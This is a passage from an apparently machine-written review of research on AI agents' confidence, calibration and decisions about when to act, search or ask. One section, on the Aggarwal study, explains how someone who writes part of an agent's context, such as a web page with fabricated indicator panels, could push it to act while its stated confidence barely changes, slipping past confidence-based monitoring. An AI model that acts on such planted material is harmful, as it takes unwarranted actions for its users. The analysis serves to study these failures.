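This seems to contradict Kaddour and colleagues' study, where confidence fell during the run. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models. Barkan and colleagues' agents also judged their own progress mid-task, while Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent assess the run with a prompt that suggested trouble. Any of these differences could reverse the trend. It would be risky to treat a rise or a fall in confidence as a warning sign until someone has checked which one predicts failure for that agent and prompt.

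### Learning from failure

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether agents become more realistic after failing. They offered each model contracts to write Python functions, in series of nine. The model could decline a contract, or accept it and gain a dollar for correct code or lose a dollar for incorrect code. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in its context. They built 512 series from 271 tasks that every model could solve and 193 that none could, with each contract equally likely to come from either group. Two later models got slightly adjusted series. On average, a model would earn nothing by accepting every contract and 50 cents per contract offered by accepting only the solvable ones.

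Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to about 50%, the ideal rate, by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before and made roughly zero profit.

The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts. Their ability to tell solvable tasks from unsolvable ones rose only slightly, and Sonnet 3.5's didn't rise at all. After failing at half of the tasks they were offered, all of the models still estimated their average chance of success at above 50%. The prompt helped with even this modest learning by telling the models that an earlier failure on an accepted contract meant they had been overconfident and "should be more judicious in the future". An agent in ordinary use gets no such reminder, and often isn't told clearly whether it succeeded.

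### Whether agents act on the number

An overconfident estimate does harm only if something depends on it. Barkan and colleagues could use the contracts to test whether decisions depended on the estimates, because each response contained both a probability and a decision.

They grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time and looked for a cut-off in each group, such that the model accepted contracts above it and declined those below. Such cut-offs predicted nearly all of the decisions. Barkan and colleagues then worked out how much each model must value money for its cut-offs to make sense. If $u(w)$ is the value of having $w$ dollars and $p_T(w)$ is the cut-off at that point, a model at its cut-off should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

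$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \big(1 - p_T(w)\big)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

A model that cares only about average profit would accept a task when its estimated chance of success is above 0.5. Suppose a model with no money accepts only above 0.7. Setting $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$ gives $u(-1) = -0.7/0.3 \approx -2.3$, so losing a dollar weighs more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were cautious in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the models' own estimates, and that the errors came from the estimates.

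The evidence for this is good but not as strong as it sounds. Barkan and colleagues count it in the models' favour that $u$ always rises with wealth, as it should for anyone who wants money. But the equation can be rearranged to

$$u(w+1) - u(w) = \frac{1 - p_T(w)}{p_T(w)}\,\big(u(w) - u(w-1)\big)$$

so once one extra dollar has positive value, every other dollar must have it too, for any cut-offs strictly between 0 and 1. That part of the test couldn't have failed. The cut-offs themselves are better evidence, although a model that accepts almost everything will fit a low cut-off whatever its reasons.

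Each model also had to write its likelihood of success and then its decision in one line, so a model that has just written "40%" may decline partly because accepting would look inconsistent. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) cites work by Pal and colleagues, who asked models for their confidence separately from observing their behaviour. They found that the two often conflicted, for instance when models placed bets or decided whether to call a tool.

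Joshi's own study used a chess variant in which each player secretly chooses a royal piece, can later transfer that status to another piece, and loses if the opponent captures it. On every turn, the model chose a move and listed the squares where the opponent's royal piece might be, with a probability for each. The game software recorded the piece's actual location.

On 62 occasions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured a piece that it had given more than a 50% chance of being royal, and it was right once. It was right in none of 22 such captures in the first batch of games and one of 40 in the second, so the result was not due to chance. A rule that let the model act alone whenever its confidence passed 50% would have approved all 62 captures.

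The other models did better, though the samples were small. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24 (4 of 10 with a larger output limit), and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. A separate benchmark also ranked Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of 15 models, so its 1 in 62 is an unusually poor result. Joshi argues that a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere, whereas about 99% of Flash-Lite's excess Brier score came from its high-confidence captures. But the Brier score squares each error, so confident mistakes count far more than less confident ones, and any overconfident model would probably show the same concentration.

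The game is useful here because the available information did so little to identify the royal piece. Joshi tried several ways of predicting it, including a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state, and none reliably beat giving every piece the same probability. With ten pieces left, that would be 10% each. A model that gives one piece 70% in that position has a judgement far above $p$, the probability its information supports. The difficulty of the task doesn't justify this, since the model could always have spread low probabilities across the pieces.

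The game provides weaker evidence about whether the model acts on its confidence. In 91 captures where Flash-Lite had listed at least two candidate squares, it took a piece on one of them only 24 times, about as often as expected by chance. The model may have been ignoring its own beliefs, but players also capture pieces for ordinary reasons. In one game it gave 70% and 20% to two squares, took a piece on a third for tactical advantage, and won because that piece happened to be royal. Judged only by the result, this would have counted as good play.

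### Evidence that only looks informative

*Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) is the strongest challenge to the idea that agents act on their stated confidence. Aggarwal asked 12 models questions that nobody can answer in advance, mostly about whether a price would be higher some days later. A model could answer with a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that the outcome was unpredictable. Aggarwal counted any answer as a commitment.

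On 40 questions about share prices, the models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two past prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of traders' technical indicators. Their stated probabilities changed much less, from an average of 4.7 points away from 50% with only the question to 7.7 points with the full panel.

A second experiment used 24 events to test whether the panel's content mattered. The models answered 24.5% of the time with a short panel containing the price and a few other figures, and 37.6% of the time with the full panel. Aggarwal then kept the asset's name on the full panel but replaced everything else with figures from another date, adjusted to be consistent with each other. The models answered 36.8% of the time, almost the same as with the true figures.

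The models behind these averages differed widely. The three Claude models produced nearly all of the effect. They answered 1.4% of the time with the short panel and 40.3% with the full one, whether its figures were true or fabricated. Four models never answered, although one mostly produced output that the software couldn't read. Three, including both OpenAI models, nearly always answered, regardless of what they saw. The other two showed only a weak effect.

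"Commitment" is also a strong word for what the models did. When Aggarwal counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, the commitment rate with the full panel on the share-price questions fell from 54.0% to 7.5%. Most of the commitments were therefore forecasts close to even odds, and a client who hears "about 53%" has not been badly misled. The forecasts still had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.250 from saying 50% every time. But answering a question is a much smaller step than cancelling an appointment, and the study doesn't show that a panel of indicators would lead an agent to cancel one.

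The questions also differ from the dentist's in that the agent can look up the clinic's closing time but no search will reveal next month's price. A cautious agent should search in the first case and decline to answer in the second. The result is still relevant because the models could evidently tell that the outcome was unpredictable, yet they often answered anyway. When Aggarwal told them to classify each question before acting, they classified about 90% as unpredictable with the full panel in view. Across the bare and full-panel conditions, they answered only 4 of the 910 questions they had classified this way. The instruction cut the answer rate with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%, while a reminder of similar length to be thorough and diligent left it at 47.6%.

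Whether a model states its estimate before or after deciding may also explain why Aggarwal reached such a different conclusion from Barkan and colleagues. Barkan and colleagues' models wrote down their estimate and then decided, and their decisions followed the estimates. In Aggarwal's main experiment, the required format put the decision before the probability, and the two did not match. When his models had to give a judgement first, their actions followed it. Nobody has run the same task in both orders, so this explanation is a guess, but it would be easy to test. If it is right, stated confidence can guide an agent's actions, provided the agent has to state it before choosing.

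Aggarwal's results suggest that someone who controls what an agent sees, such as the owner of a web page or the sender of an email, may not need to convince the agent of anything to get it to act. If a professional layout is enough to make the agent act when it would otherwise decline, a safeguard that monitors its stated confidence might detect almost no change. Checking the material for contradictions wouldn't help much either, since Aggarwal's fabricated panels contained none. An attacker would have to match the subject, though, because the models answered only 3.5% of the time when the panels belonged to a different asset.

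Aggarwal didn't test an actual attack, and he measured the small change in stated probability in a different experiment from the fabricated panels. Still, it would be unwise to let an agent take an irreversible action based on its own confidence when an outsider has written part of its context. The dentist agent might see a polished booking page with charts of "typical Friday availability", but even accurate charts wouldn't show whether a slot is free this Friday.

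Aggarwal also tried to train a small, 3-billion-parameter model to decline questions, using 540 invented cases, mostly about dice, coins, jars and timers. Afterwards it answered none of the 40 share-price questions but still answered questions that the panel could settle. The training depended on the model having room to reason. When the response format left no room, accuracy on the answerable questions fell sharply, and the models trained with the main recipe stated an average confidence of 84% but were right 57% of the time. The training examples contained only two probabilities, 90% and 10%, so the model had little chance to learn what a number in between should mean.

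### Training confidence on the outcome

One way to get a better estimate of an agent's chance of success than the agent gives when simply asked is to look at how similar cases went. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) retrieves past attempts for this purpose, without any training. It tested the method on AppWorld, a set of agent tasks in which failed runs tend to show no obvious errors. At predicting success, the agents' stated confidence scored an average of 0.72 across four models, while the retrieved cases scored 0.86. The method judges a run only after it has finished, so it can catch bad work but can't stop the agent from taking a bad first step.

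The other way is to train the agent to state better numbers. Hathidara does this with a reward that depends on how the whole run ends. The agent writes an action and a confidence $c$ at every step. In each round of training, it attempts the same task six times, and each attempt ends in success ($Y = 1$) or failure ($Y = 0$). Every step takes the outcome of its attempt as its label, and the confidence earns

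$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

which is the Brier score turned into a reward. A step in a failed attempt earns 0.19 if the agent said 0.9 and 0.96 if it said 0.2. The training method then compares each step with the others for that task:

$$A = (Y - \bar{Y}) + (r - \bar{r})$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages over the six attempts. A positive $A$ makes the agent more likely to produce the same action and confidence again, so the training rewards both success and accurate prediction. The labels require no extra attempts, because they come from the ones already needed for training.

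In the live ALFWorld tests, Hathidara added a small bonus to stop the confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1. In one version, the bonus is $0.1 \times 4c(1-c)$, which is largest at $c = 0.5$. This changes the best answer. Without the bonus, the agent earns most on average by reporting the true probability $p$. With it, the best report is

$$c = \frac{p + 0.2}{1.4}$$

which is 0.14 for a hopeless task and 0.86 for a certain one. At the 5.7% share of steps that belonged to successful runs, it is 0.18, and the trained agent's average confidence was 0.16. Some of the overconfidence that remained was therefore built into the reward. Hathidara also notes that the bonus makes the agent's confidence somewhat worse at ranking steps.

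Four versions of the reward lowered ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. A control agent rewarded only for completing tasks and writing its confidence in the right format had an ECE of 0.43. As with the Brier score, much of the drop came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

It is harder to show that the agent learned to tell good runs from bad ones, because successful runs end early and failed ones go on longer, so late steps nearly always belong to failures. About 20% of the untrained agent's runs succeeded, but those runs contained only 5.7% of its steps. A rule that ignores the task and just lowers the confidence estimate at each step had an AUROC of 0.82 over all steps, higher than the untrained agent (0.74) and all the trained versions (0.74 to 0.80).

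Hathidara avoids this problem by looking only at the first three steps, where the step counter predicts success no better than chance. On those steps, training raised AUROC from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, between 56% and 66% belonged to successful attempts, up from 49% before training. The agent completed about as many tasks as before.

Nearly all of the gain came from telling easier tasks from harder ones. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, the trained agents were not detectably better than the untrained one at telling successes from failures in those early steps. An agent that recognises a hard task can decide whether to start it, but choosing between two plans for the same task would require this second ability. In TextWorld, another text game, early confidence did separate successful from failed attempts at the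 same task better after training, but Hathidara couldn't tell whether the calibration reward caused this or the agent had just learned to write its confidence in the required format more often.

Most of these experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, as the agent, and each live version was trained only once. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 0.70 to 0.73, which is within the margin of error. It is unknown whether much stronger models would gain anything.

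The method could in principle teach an agent about feasibility if some of the training tasks were impossible. Every attempt at such a task would fail, and the reward would push the agent's confidence down from the first step. The agent could learn to recognize an impossible task when the request shows why it can't be done. But if the obstacle is that a clinic closes early, the agent can't know this until it searches the schedule. Before then, the best it could learn to report is the average success rate for clinics of that kind.

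## Deciding when to look, ask or commit

When an agent doesn't know whether its plan can work, it can act anyway, do nothing, or gather more information first. The best choice depends on how likely the plan is to be feasible and how bad each outcome would be.

Suppose the dentist's patient gains 10 points from a Friday appointment and loses 8 by giving up the Thursday one, and searching the clinic's schedule subtracts 1. Based on the agent's information, the chance of a free Friday slot is 0.70. The search would show for certain whether one is free, and the agent can book any slot it finds.

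| Choice | Expected value at 0.70 | Expected value at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel Thursday at once | 0.70 × 10 − 8 = −1 | 0.95 × 10 − 8 = 1.5 |
| Keep Thursday and do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Search first, cancel only if there is a slot | 0.70 × (10 − 8) − 1 = 0.4 | 0.95 × (10 − 8) − 1 = 0.9 |

An agent that puts the probability at the warranted 0.70 searches first. An agent that puts it at 0.95 expects to gain 1.5 by cancelling at once and only 0.9 by searching, so it skips the search. On average it then loses 1, when searching would have gained 0.4. Both agents lack the same fact, but the second doesn't look for it because its confidence is 0.25 too high. This may be one reason why the agents in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' tests so rarely inspected the state before acting.

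The value of information is the value of the best choice with the answer minus the value of the best choice without it. At 0.70, the best choice without a search is to do nothing, which is worth 0, and a free search would raise that to 1.4. At 0.95, cancelling at once seems to be worth 1.5 and a free search would raise that to 1.9, so the search looks worth only 0.4, less than it costs. The idea comes from 1960s decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to agents that talk to people. The agent asks the question with the highest value after costs, and acts once no question is worth its cost.

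More generally, let success be worth $V$, an attempt cost $C$, and a conclusive check cost $k$. Checking first is the best choice when

$$\frac{k}{V - C} < p < 1 - \frac{k}{C}$$

which in the dentist case means between 0.5 and 0.875. An agent that says 0.85 is overconfident but still searches, while one that says 0.45 gives up on a plan that was worth checking. Near a limit, a small change in confidence can change many decisions. Barkan and colleagues saw something like this in their coding contracts, where a modest drop in overconfidence caused a large drop in risky decisions, which they attribute to the models' aversion to risk.

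Some checks are worth less. Counting the clinic's dentists would move the probability to 0.90 or 0.50, with equal chances. At 0.90 the agent would cancel at once, for an expected gain of 1, and at 0.50 it would do nothing. The count is therefore worth 0.5, compared with 1.4 for the schedule, and the agent should skip it if it costs 1.

### Whether models follow such a rule

A correct probability helps only if the agent acts on it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave ten models exam questions and let them decline to answer. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and declining earned nothing. Answering scores better than declining on average only if the chance of being right is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, which is about 91% for a penalty of 10 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

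The models declined to answer barely more often as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%. At that confidence, it should have declined most questions when the penalty was 10 or more, but its choices matched the rule only 26% of the time.

The researchers then applied the rule themselves, using each model's stated confidence. Every model scored better, with GPT-5-mini rising from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. But all ten scores were still below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. Applying the rule corrected how stated confidence was turned into decisions, but that confidence was still too high.

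In that test a model could not look anything up, but in *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) it can. In the paper's simplest task, one of three boxes holds a prize. The model can commit to a box or check one first, which multiplies the eventual prize by $\gamma < 1$. The best strategy is to commit once the most likely box has a probability above $\gamma$ of holding the prize.

Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, played the best strategy in 94% of cases when its prompt included the boxes' probabilities, and in 23% when it didn't. This comparison exaggerates the improvement in reasoning, because no player can find the best strategy without knowing the probabilities. It is fairer to compare the 94% with the model's result when it had the probabilities but reasoning was switched off, which was 20%. The model can do the calculation, but it needs both the probabilities and reasoning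 switched on.

The gains were much smaller in a coding task, where the agent had to load a data file whose format it could only guess from the filename. It could test one feature of the format at a time or run its code without testing. Without explicit probabilities, the agent always ran a test before its first attempt at the code, even when running the code carried the smaller penalty. Training on the task didn't change this. When given probabilities from a small separate model, the agent adapted to the penalties, but its average reward rose only from 0.229 to 0.240 without training and from 0.259 to 0.268 with it.

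This agent made the opposite mistake from the dentist agent by checking when guessing would have been better. An agent that always checks first is safer than one that never does, but we can't tell much from its caution about how well it judges its plans.

### Guessing the map or exploring it

An agent that faces many unknown facts has to decide how far to plan on guesses. Huang and colleagues call this planning commitment and compare two extremes:

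- A conservative agent plans only on facts that the task states or that it has observed. These rarely suffice to reach the goal, so it aims for a subgoal, such as an unexplored room, and extends the plan when it gets there.
- An aggressive agent assumes a value for every missing fact, plans all the way to the goal, and replans only when the environment rejects an action.

The researchers tested both in two environments. The first was Coin Collector, with 100 maps and every connection hidden. Aggressive agents played it once without help and once with ten statistics, or priors, about the maps, such as that room 2 was directly east of room 1 in 86% of them. The second was a version of ALFWorld with 100 five-room households, in which the agent had to move an object to another room without knowing the layout or where anything was. Agents got no statistics here, but the researchers furnished the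 rooms realistically so that common sense would help.

The models were DeepSeek-Flash, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. These are their results in Coin Collector when they wrote the plans themselves, with the range across the three models:

| Strategy | Maps solved | Failed attempts per map | Model calls per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 100% | 0.00 to 0.09 | 4.2 to 4.5 |
| Aggressive, no priors | 99% to 100% | 2.6 to 3.1 | 3.6 to 4.1 |
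| Aggressive, with priors | 100% | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.5 to 2.6 |

Nearly every run succeeded, so success rates alone would not show the difference between aggressive and conservative planning. With priors, aggressive planning needed 41% to 43% fewer model calls but failed about one and a half times per map. Without priors, it needed 3% to 19% fewer calls and failed about three times per map.

These figures give a rough limit on how much harm a failed action can do, measured in model calls, before aggressive planning is worse overall. With priors, the harm must be equivalent to less than about 1.1 to 1.4 calls, depending on the model. Without priors, it must be equivalent to less than a third of a call. Walking into a wall in a text game might fall within that limit, but cancelling an appointment wouldn't.

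In ALFWorld, aggressive planning used 33% fewer calls than conservative planning with DeepSeek-Flash and 38% fewer with Qwen, but again failed more often. Gemini attempted only ten of these problems, and its conservative planner used slightly fewer calls. In Coin Collector, longer routes increased the differences in both calls and failures. Conservative planners needed more calls because they had to see every room on the way, while aggressive planners had to guess more and so had more chances to be wrong.

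In other runs, the models described the problem in PDDL and left the planning to a classical planner. Aggressive agents again failed more often in Coin Collector, but errors in the descriptions made the comparison less clear. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, often did not update the agent's location. In ALFWorld, its aggressive version failed slightly less often than its conservative one (10.7 against 11.6 failed attempts per problem).

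These results don't measure overconfidence, because the prompts told the aggressive agents to infer whatever was missing, so a wrong guess reflects the instruction as much as misjudgement. The conservative agents also never received the priors. An agent could use the priors to decide where to look first, without assuming what it will find, and might then make fewer calls without failing often. Huang and colleagues leave this approach to future work.

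### When a probability becomes a fact

Huang and colleagues also report that the models treat priors almost as facts. When agents planned aggressively, more than half of their plans used a connection they had not observed. In the PDDL versions, at least 30% of the connections were unobserved. Conservative agents used almost no unobserved connections. When priors were available, more of the assumed connections came from them, and the models relied most on the priors with the highest percentages.

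Part of this follows from the PDDL format. An ordinary PDDL file either includes a connection or omits it, and has no way to record that the connection is present 83% of the time. A model that has to fill the gaps is guessing sensibly when it picks the likelier option, but the risk grows when a plan depends on several such guesses. If a route relies on three independent connections, each with an 83% chance of being present, it works only 57% of the time, and the file doesn't record this.

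Gemini's errors are better evidence of over-reliance. The priors cut its failures from wrong guesses by 46%, from 2.38 to 1.29 per map, but failures in which its plan contradicted information it already had rose from 0.47 to 0.79. In some of these cases, Gemini put a high-probability connection back into the file after observing that it wasn't there, which is a mistake however good the prior is. The other two models made slightly fewer errors of contradiction with priors than without.

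The priors in these tests were accurate because the researchers calculated them from the same 100 maps that the agents had to solve. Nobody has yet run the agents with wrong or outdated statistics, so the harm from trusting a bad prior is a reasonable but untested inference. A natural test would be to give a dentist agent an old list of opening hours.

### Mixing the two strategies

Huang and colleagues tried two hybrids. In the fixed version, the agent starts aggressively and turns conservative after a set number of failures. In the free version, the model chooses whether to aim for a subgoal or fill in the missing facts.

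With priors available, the fixed hybrid cut the planners' failed attempts from about 1.5 per map to between 1.0 and 1.1, but used 0.2 to 0.4 extra calls. The free hybrid behaved almost exactly like the aggressive agent. Without priors, DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen failed much less often when free to choose, 1.1 to 1.2 times per map instead of 2.6 to 3.1, so these two models adjusted their caution to some extent. Gemini adjusted less, failing 2.2 times instead of 2.7. In the PDDL runs, some hybrids did worse than both pure strategies.

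The fixed hybrid becomes cautious only after a failure, which is acceptable when failures are minor but too late if the agent has already cancelled the Thursday appointment. Huang and colleagues recommend conservative planning when failures are serious or hard to reverse, and aggressive planning when they are minor and the priors are reliable. An agent could also make this choice for each action, guessing freely about searches but checking before cancellations.

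### When only a person knows

Some facts aren't in any database the agent can query, so it has to ask someone. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built a method called REVOIR that decides when to do so. At each turn, an LLM does the following:

1. It writes down several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation.
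2. It simulates the user's answer to each candidate question, and estimates how good the agent's next action would be after that answer.
3. It compares the best question, minus the cost of asking and answering, with acting immediately, and picks the better option.

REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, in a set of simulated cooking tasks. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than REVOIR.

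REVOIR also responded to how serious a mistake would be. In a question-answering task where the simulated user could correct a bad answer, it asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections, while all the other methods asked more. In the dentist calculation, an easy correction would reduce the penalty of 8 and make searching first less valuable.

Ordinary agents didn't make this trade-off well. In tests by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning effort above "low". They suspect the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether it knew enough to give one.

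REVOIR deals with uncertainty about what the user wants, not about whether a plan can work, and its users were simulated. But the same comparison applies when a dispatcher knows that a truck has broken down and the agent doesn't.

### What a missing fact is worth

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on problems of this kind in *From Questions to Decisions*. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, contains 43 planning tasks such as routing vans, assigning nurses and scheduling flights. The agent receives a short request and a set of records. An operator, who is a person or an LLM playing one, knows about five facts per task that are missing from the records or contradict them, for example that a road has closed today. The agent can ask questions, use an optimisation solver, and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it twice.

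The operator answers only questions about a specific object, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?" Otherwise the agent could get all the other constraints with one question. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), which studies people and models playing a cooperative version of Battleship, also restricts questions so that players can't just ask where all the ships are. The restriction better tests how well an agent chooses questions, but it also makes the task harder than real life, where it would be sensible to ask a dispatcher, "Has anything changed today?"

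Because each task is an optimisation problem, software can calculate how much each hidden fact matters. It first gives every plan $x$ a loss $\ell$. The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for an infeasible one. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best, up to a maximum of 1. Now suppose the agent already knows a set $S$ of the hidden facts but not the fact $h$. The regret of not knowing $h$ is

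$$\Delta_h(S) = \min_{x} \max\{\ell(x;\theta_S),\ \ell(x;\theta_{S \cup \{h\}})\}$$

where $\theta_S$ is the problem without $h$ and $\theta_{S \cup \{h\}}$ is the problem with it. For each plan, the software takes the worse of its two losses, and then it finds the plan for which this worse loss is smallest. That plan is the safest choice for an agent that doesn't know which problem it faces, and its worse loss is the regret. If a single plan is best in both problems, the regret is zero and the agent has no need to ask.

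In one task, the agent plans door-to-door rides with two vehicles and must keep the total distance short. The records give vehicle 1's return deadline as 11:40, but today it is 10:00. For an agent that knows only the records, the regret for this fact is 0.353, because the safe choice is to plan for 10:00, and that plan would be about 35% longer than necessary if the deadline were really 11:40.

Once the agent knows all the other hidden facts, the regret of the 10:00 deadline falls to 0.007, presumably because those facts have already ruled out most of the plans that would keep vehicle 1 out late. By contrast, the regret of a 25-minute limit on each ride rises from 0 on its own to 0.141 once the rest is known. So an agent can't rank its questions just once at the start, because each answer changes how useful the others are. A method that looks only one question ahead, as REVOIR does, could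 also stop too early if two facts matter only in combination.

A fact can worsen the best possible outcome without changing which plan is best. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from \$3,250 to \$2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so its regret is zero given the other facts. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe and has a regret of 0.093.

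Tang and colleagues use this to test whether agents ask selectively. Many tasks include "twins", hidden facts that sound like relevant ones but have a regret of zero. In the ride task, vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, but the best plan is the same whether or not the agent knows this. An agent that thinks about its plan should ask about vehicle 1 first, while one that asks indiscriminately will uncover the facts about both vehicles.

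In Battleship, by contrast, *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* scores a question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the hidden board. A question about a twin would score well even though its answer can't improve the plan. To compare the two approaches, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a version of REVOIR that maximised information gain. With GPT-5.4-mini, this version answered about as well as the original in one setting but needed more questions.

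Regret doesn't account for probability, which limits its use for judging confidence. The dentist agent should search at 0.70 but not at 0.95, if 0.95 is warranted. Similarly, an agent with good reason to think that return times almost never change could reasonably skip the question about vehicle 1 if questions were heavily penalized. That is a weak justification in Ask2Decide, because the score doesn't penalize questions and the operator can send up to 15 messages.

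### What the agents asked

Tang and colleagues tested four models, each with and without the hidden facts supplied at the start. The agents knew that their first plan would count. Depending on the model, 5% to 28% of first plans were infeasible when the agents were given all the facts, compared with 58% to 98% when they had to ask for the missing ones.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss of first plan | Loss with all facts supplied | Loss of final plan |
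|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 |

For every model, missing facts caused more loss than difficulty with the planning itself, but the balance varied with task size. On the 17 large tasks that make up most of the hardest group, DeepSeek's first plans had a loss of 0.59 even with all the facts, so better questions alone would not have been enough to fix them.

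The agents were poor at picking out the facts that mattered. Before their first plan, three of the models had learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant twins. GLM asked almost nothing and learned almost nothing. Operators sometimes volunteer facts, but the gap between relevant and irrelevant facts is similar, at 5 to 12 percentage points, when we count only those the agent asked about. Each task was run only once, so even the largest gap is uncertain.

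On the 17 large tasks, the preference for relevant facts over the twins disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on any of the smaller tasks, and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. Asking more questions doesn't help much if the agent hasn't worked out which answers could change its plan.

### Why rejected plans hide poor asking

The models' losses differed much less on their final plans than on their first ones. GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini and DeepSeek had losses between 0.60 and 0.82 on their first plans, and between 0.42 and 0.45 after up to two revisions. GLM asked almost no questions, but its loss still fell from 0.98 to 0.62.

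When a plan is rejected, the agent learns without asking that something is wrong, and often which part of the plan is at fault. Tang and colleagues therefore use the first plan's score to measure asking and report the final plan's score separately. The distinction also matters outside the benchmark, because an agent may act on a plan before anyone can reject it. A dispatcher can reject a list of routes before anyone drives them, but the dentist's patient may hear about the plan only after the agent has cancelled Thursday's appointment.

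How much a rejection helps depends on who delivers it. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the smaller tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent, and compared them with an LLM in the same role:

| Operator | Withheld the correcting fact after a wrong plan | First plan infeasible | Final plan infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 43% of replies | 32.9% | 7.6% |
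| Default LLM | 7% of replies | 48.5% | 6.1% |

People often said only that the plan was wrong, while the LLM nearly always explained why, which let the agent repair its plan without asking. The agent's first plans were worse with the LLM than with people, but its final plans were slightly better.

Simulated users cause a related problem in customer-service tests. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulated customer with 451 people on 165 tasks from $\tau$-bench. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose LLMs in the customer's role, up to 77.8% of the time. These simulators tended to give their details all at once and stay polite when the agent made mistakes. A real customer might say only that they need help with a return. If the simulator also gives the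 order number at the start, the test can't show whether the agent would have asked for it.

Tang and colleagues built a second simulated operator, CalOp, from the human sessions and used it for the main results. CalOp leaves the correcting fact out of 48% of its replies to wrong plans, which is close to the human rate. The agent's final plans were about as good with CalOp as with people.

The match is much less clear for first plans, which are what the benchmark scores. With CalOp, DeepSeek's first plan was infeasible on 16 of the 24 smaller tasks. The human sessions covered 22 of those tasks, so the failure rate with CalOp on the shared tasks was at least 64% (14 of 22), about twice the rate with human operators. The operator may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of runs used different solvers and the CalOp figure comes from a single run per task. One possible explanation is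 that software forces CalOp to refuse broad questions, while the human operators were only instructed to refuse them. The range of 58% to 98% may therefore overstate how often these agents would fail with real people. The problem still occurs with human operators, where supplying all the facts cut DeepSeek's rate of infeasible first plans from 32.9% to 6.3%.

### Missing information and misplaced confidence

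An infeasible first plan in Ask2Decide shows that the agent failed to get the information it needed. It doesn't by itself show overconfidence, because nobody asked the agents how likely their plans were to work. Submitting a plan is also weak evidence of confidence, since the task required one and gave no credit for declining. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans were feasible on 42% of tasks. If it had estimated their chances at about 42% on average, its confidence would have matched its overall record, and its fault would have been in choosing questions. If it had estimated 90%, it would also have been overconfident, and the dentist calculation suggests that this could be why it stopped asking.

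The two faults need different remedies. An agent that has low confidence in its plan but can't identify which fact would settle the matter needs help ranking its questions, and Tang and colleagues suggest using the solver to do this. An agent that wrongly treats its information as complete won't use the ranking. Researchers could tell the two faults apart by asking for a probability of feasibility just before the first plan, and again after supplying one relevant fact or one twin. If the plan keeps vehicle 1 out until eleven, a well-calibrated agent's confidence should change when it is told that the vehicle is due back early. Its confidence should barely change when it is told when vehicle 2 is due, if the plan already brings that vehicle back in time.

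## Choosing plans by comparing judgements made from different information

An agent that wrongly believes it has all the facts has no reason to ask for more. Wang and colleagues try to catch this mistake by giving several agents different records of the run so far and having them all rate the same plan. If only an agent with one particular record rates the plan well, they treat confidence in the plan as suspect.

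EPC-AW (Epistemic Planning Calibration Agentic Workflow) answers more questions correctly than the systems it was compared with. However, the paper's selection rule, as printed, doesn't pick the plans that its text describes, and no experiment tests whether the system makes the planner's confidence more accurate.

### One round of the workflow

EPC-AW has three agents that run on the same LLM. The Planner proposes steps, the Executor carries them out with tools such as web search, and the Diagnoser judges whether each result met the plan. All three can read a shared memory, which contains the user's question, a description of each agent's role and the evidence from steps that worked. Each agent also has a private memory:

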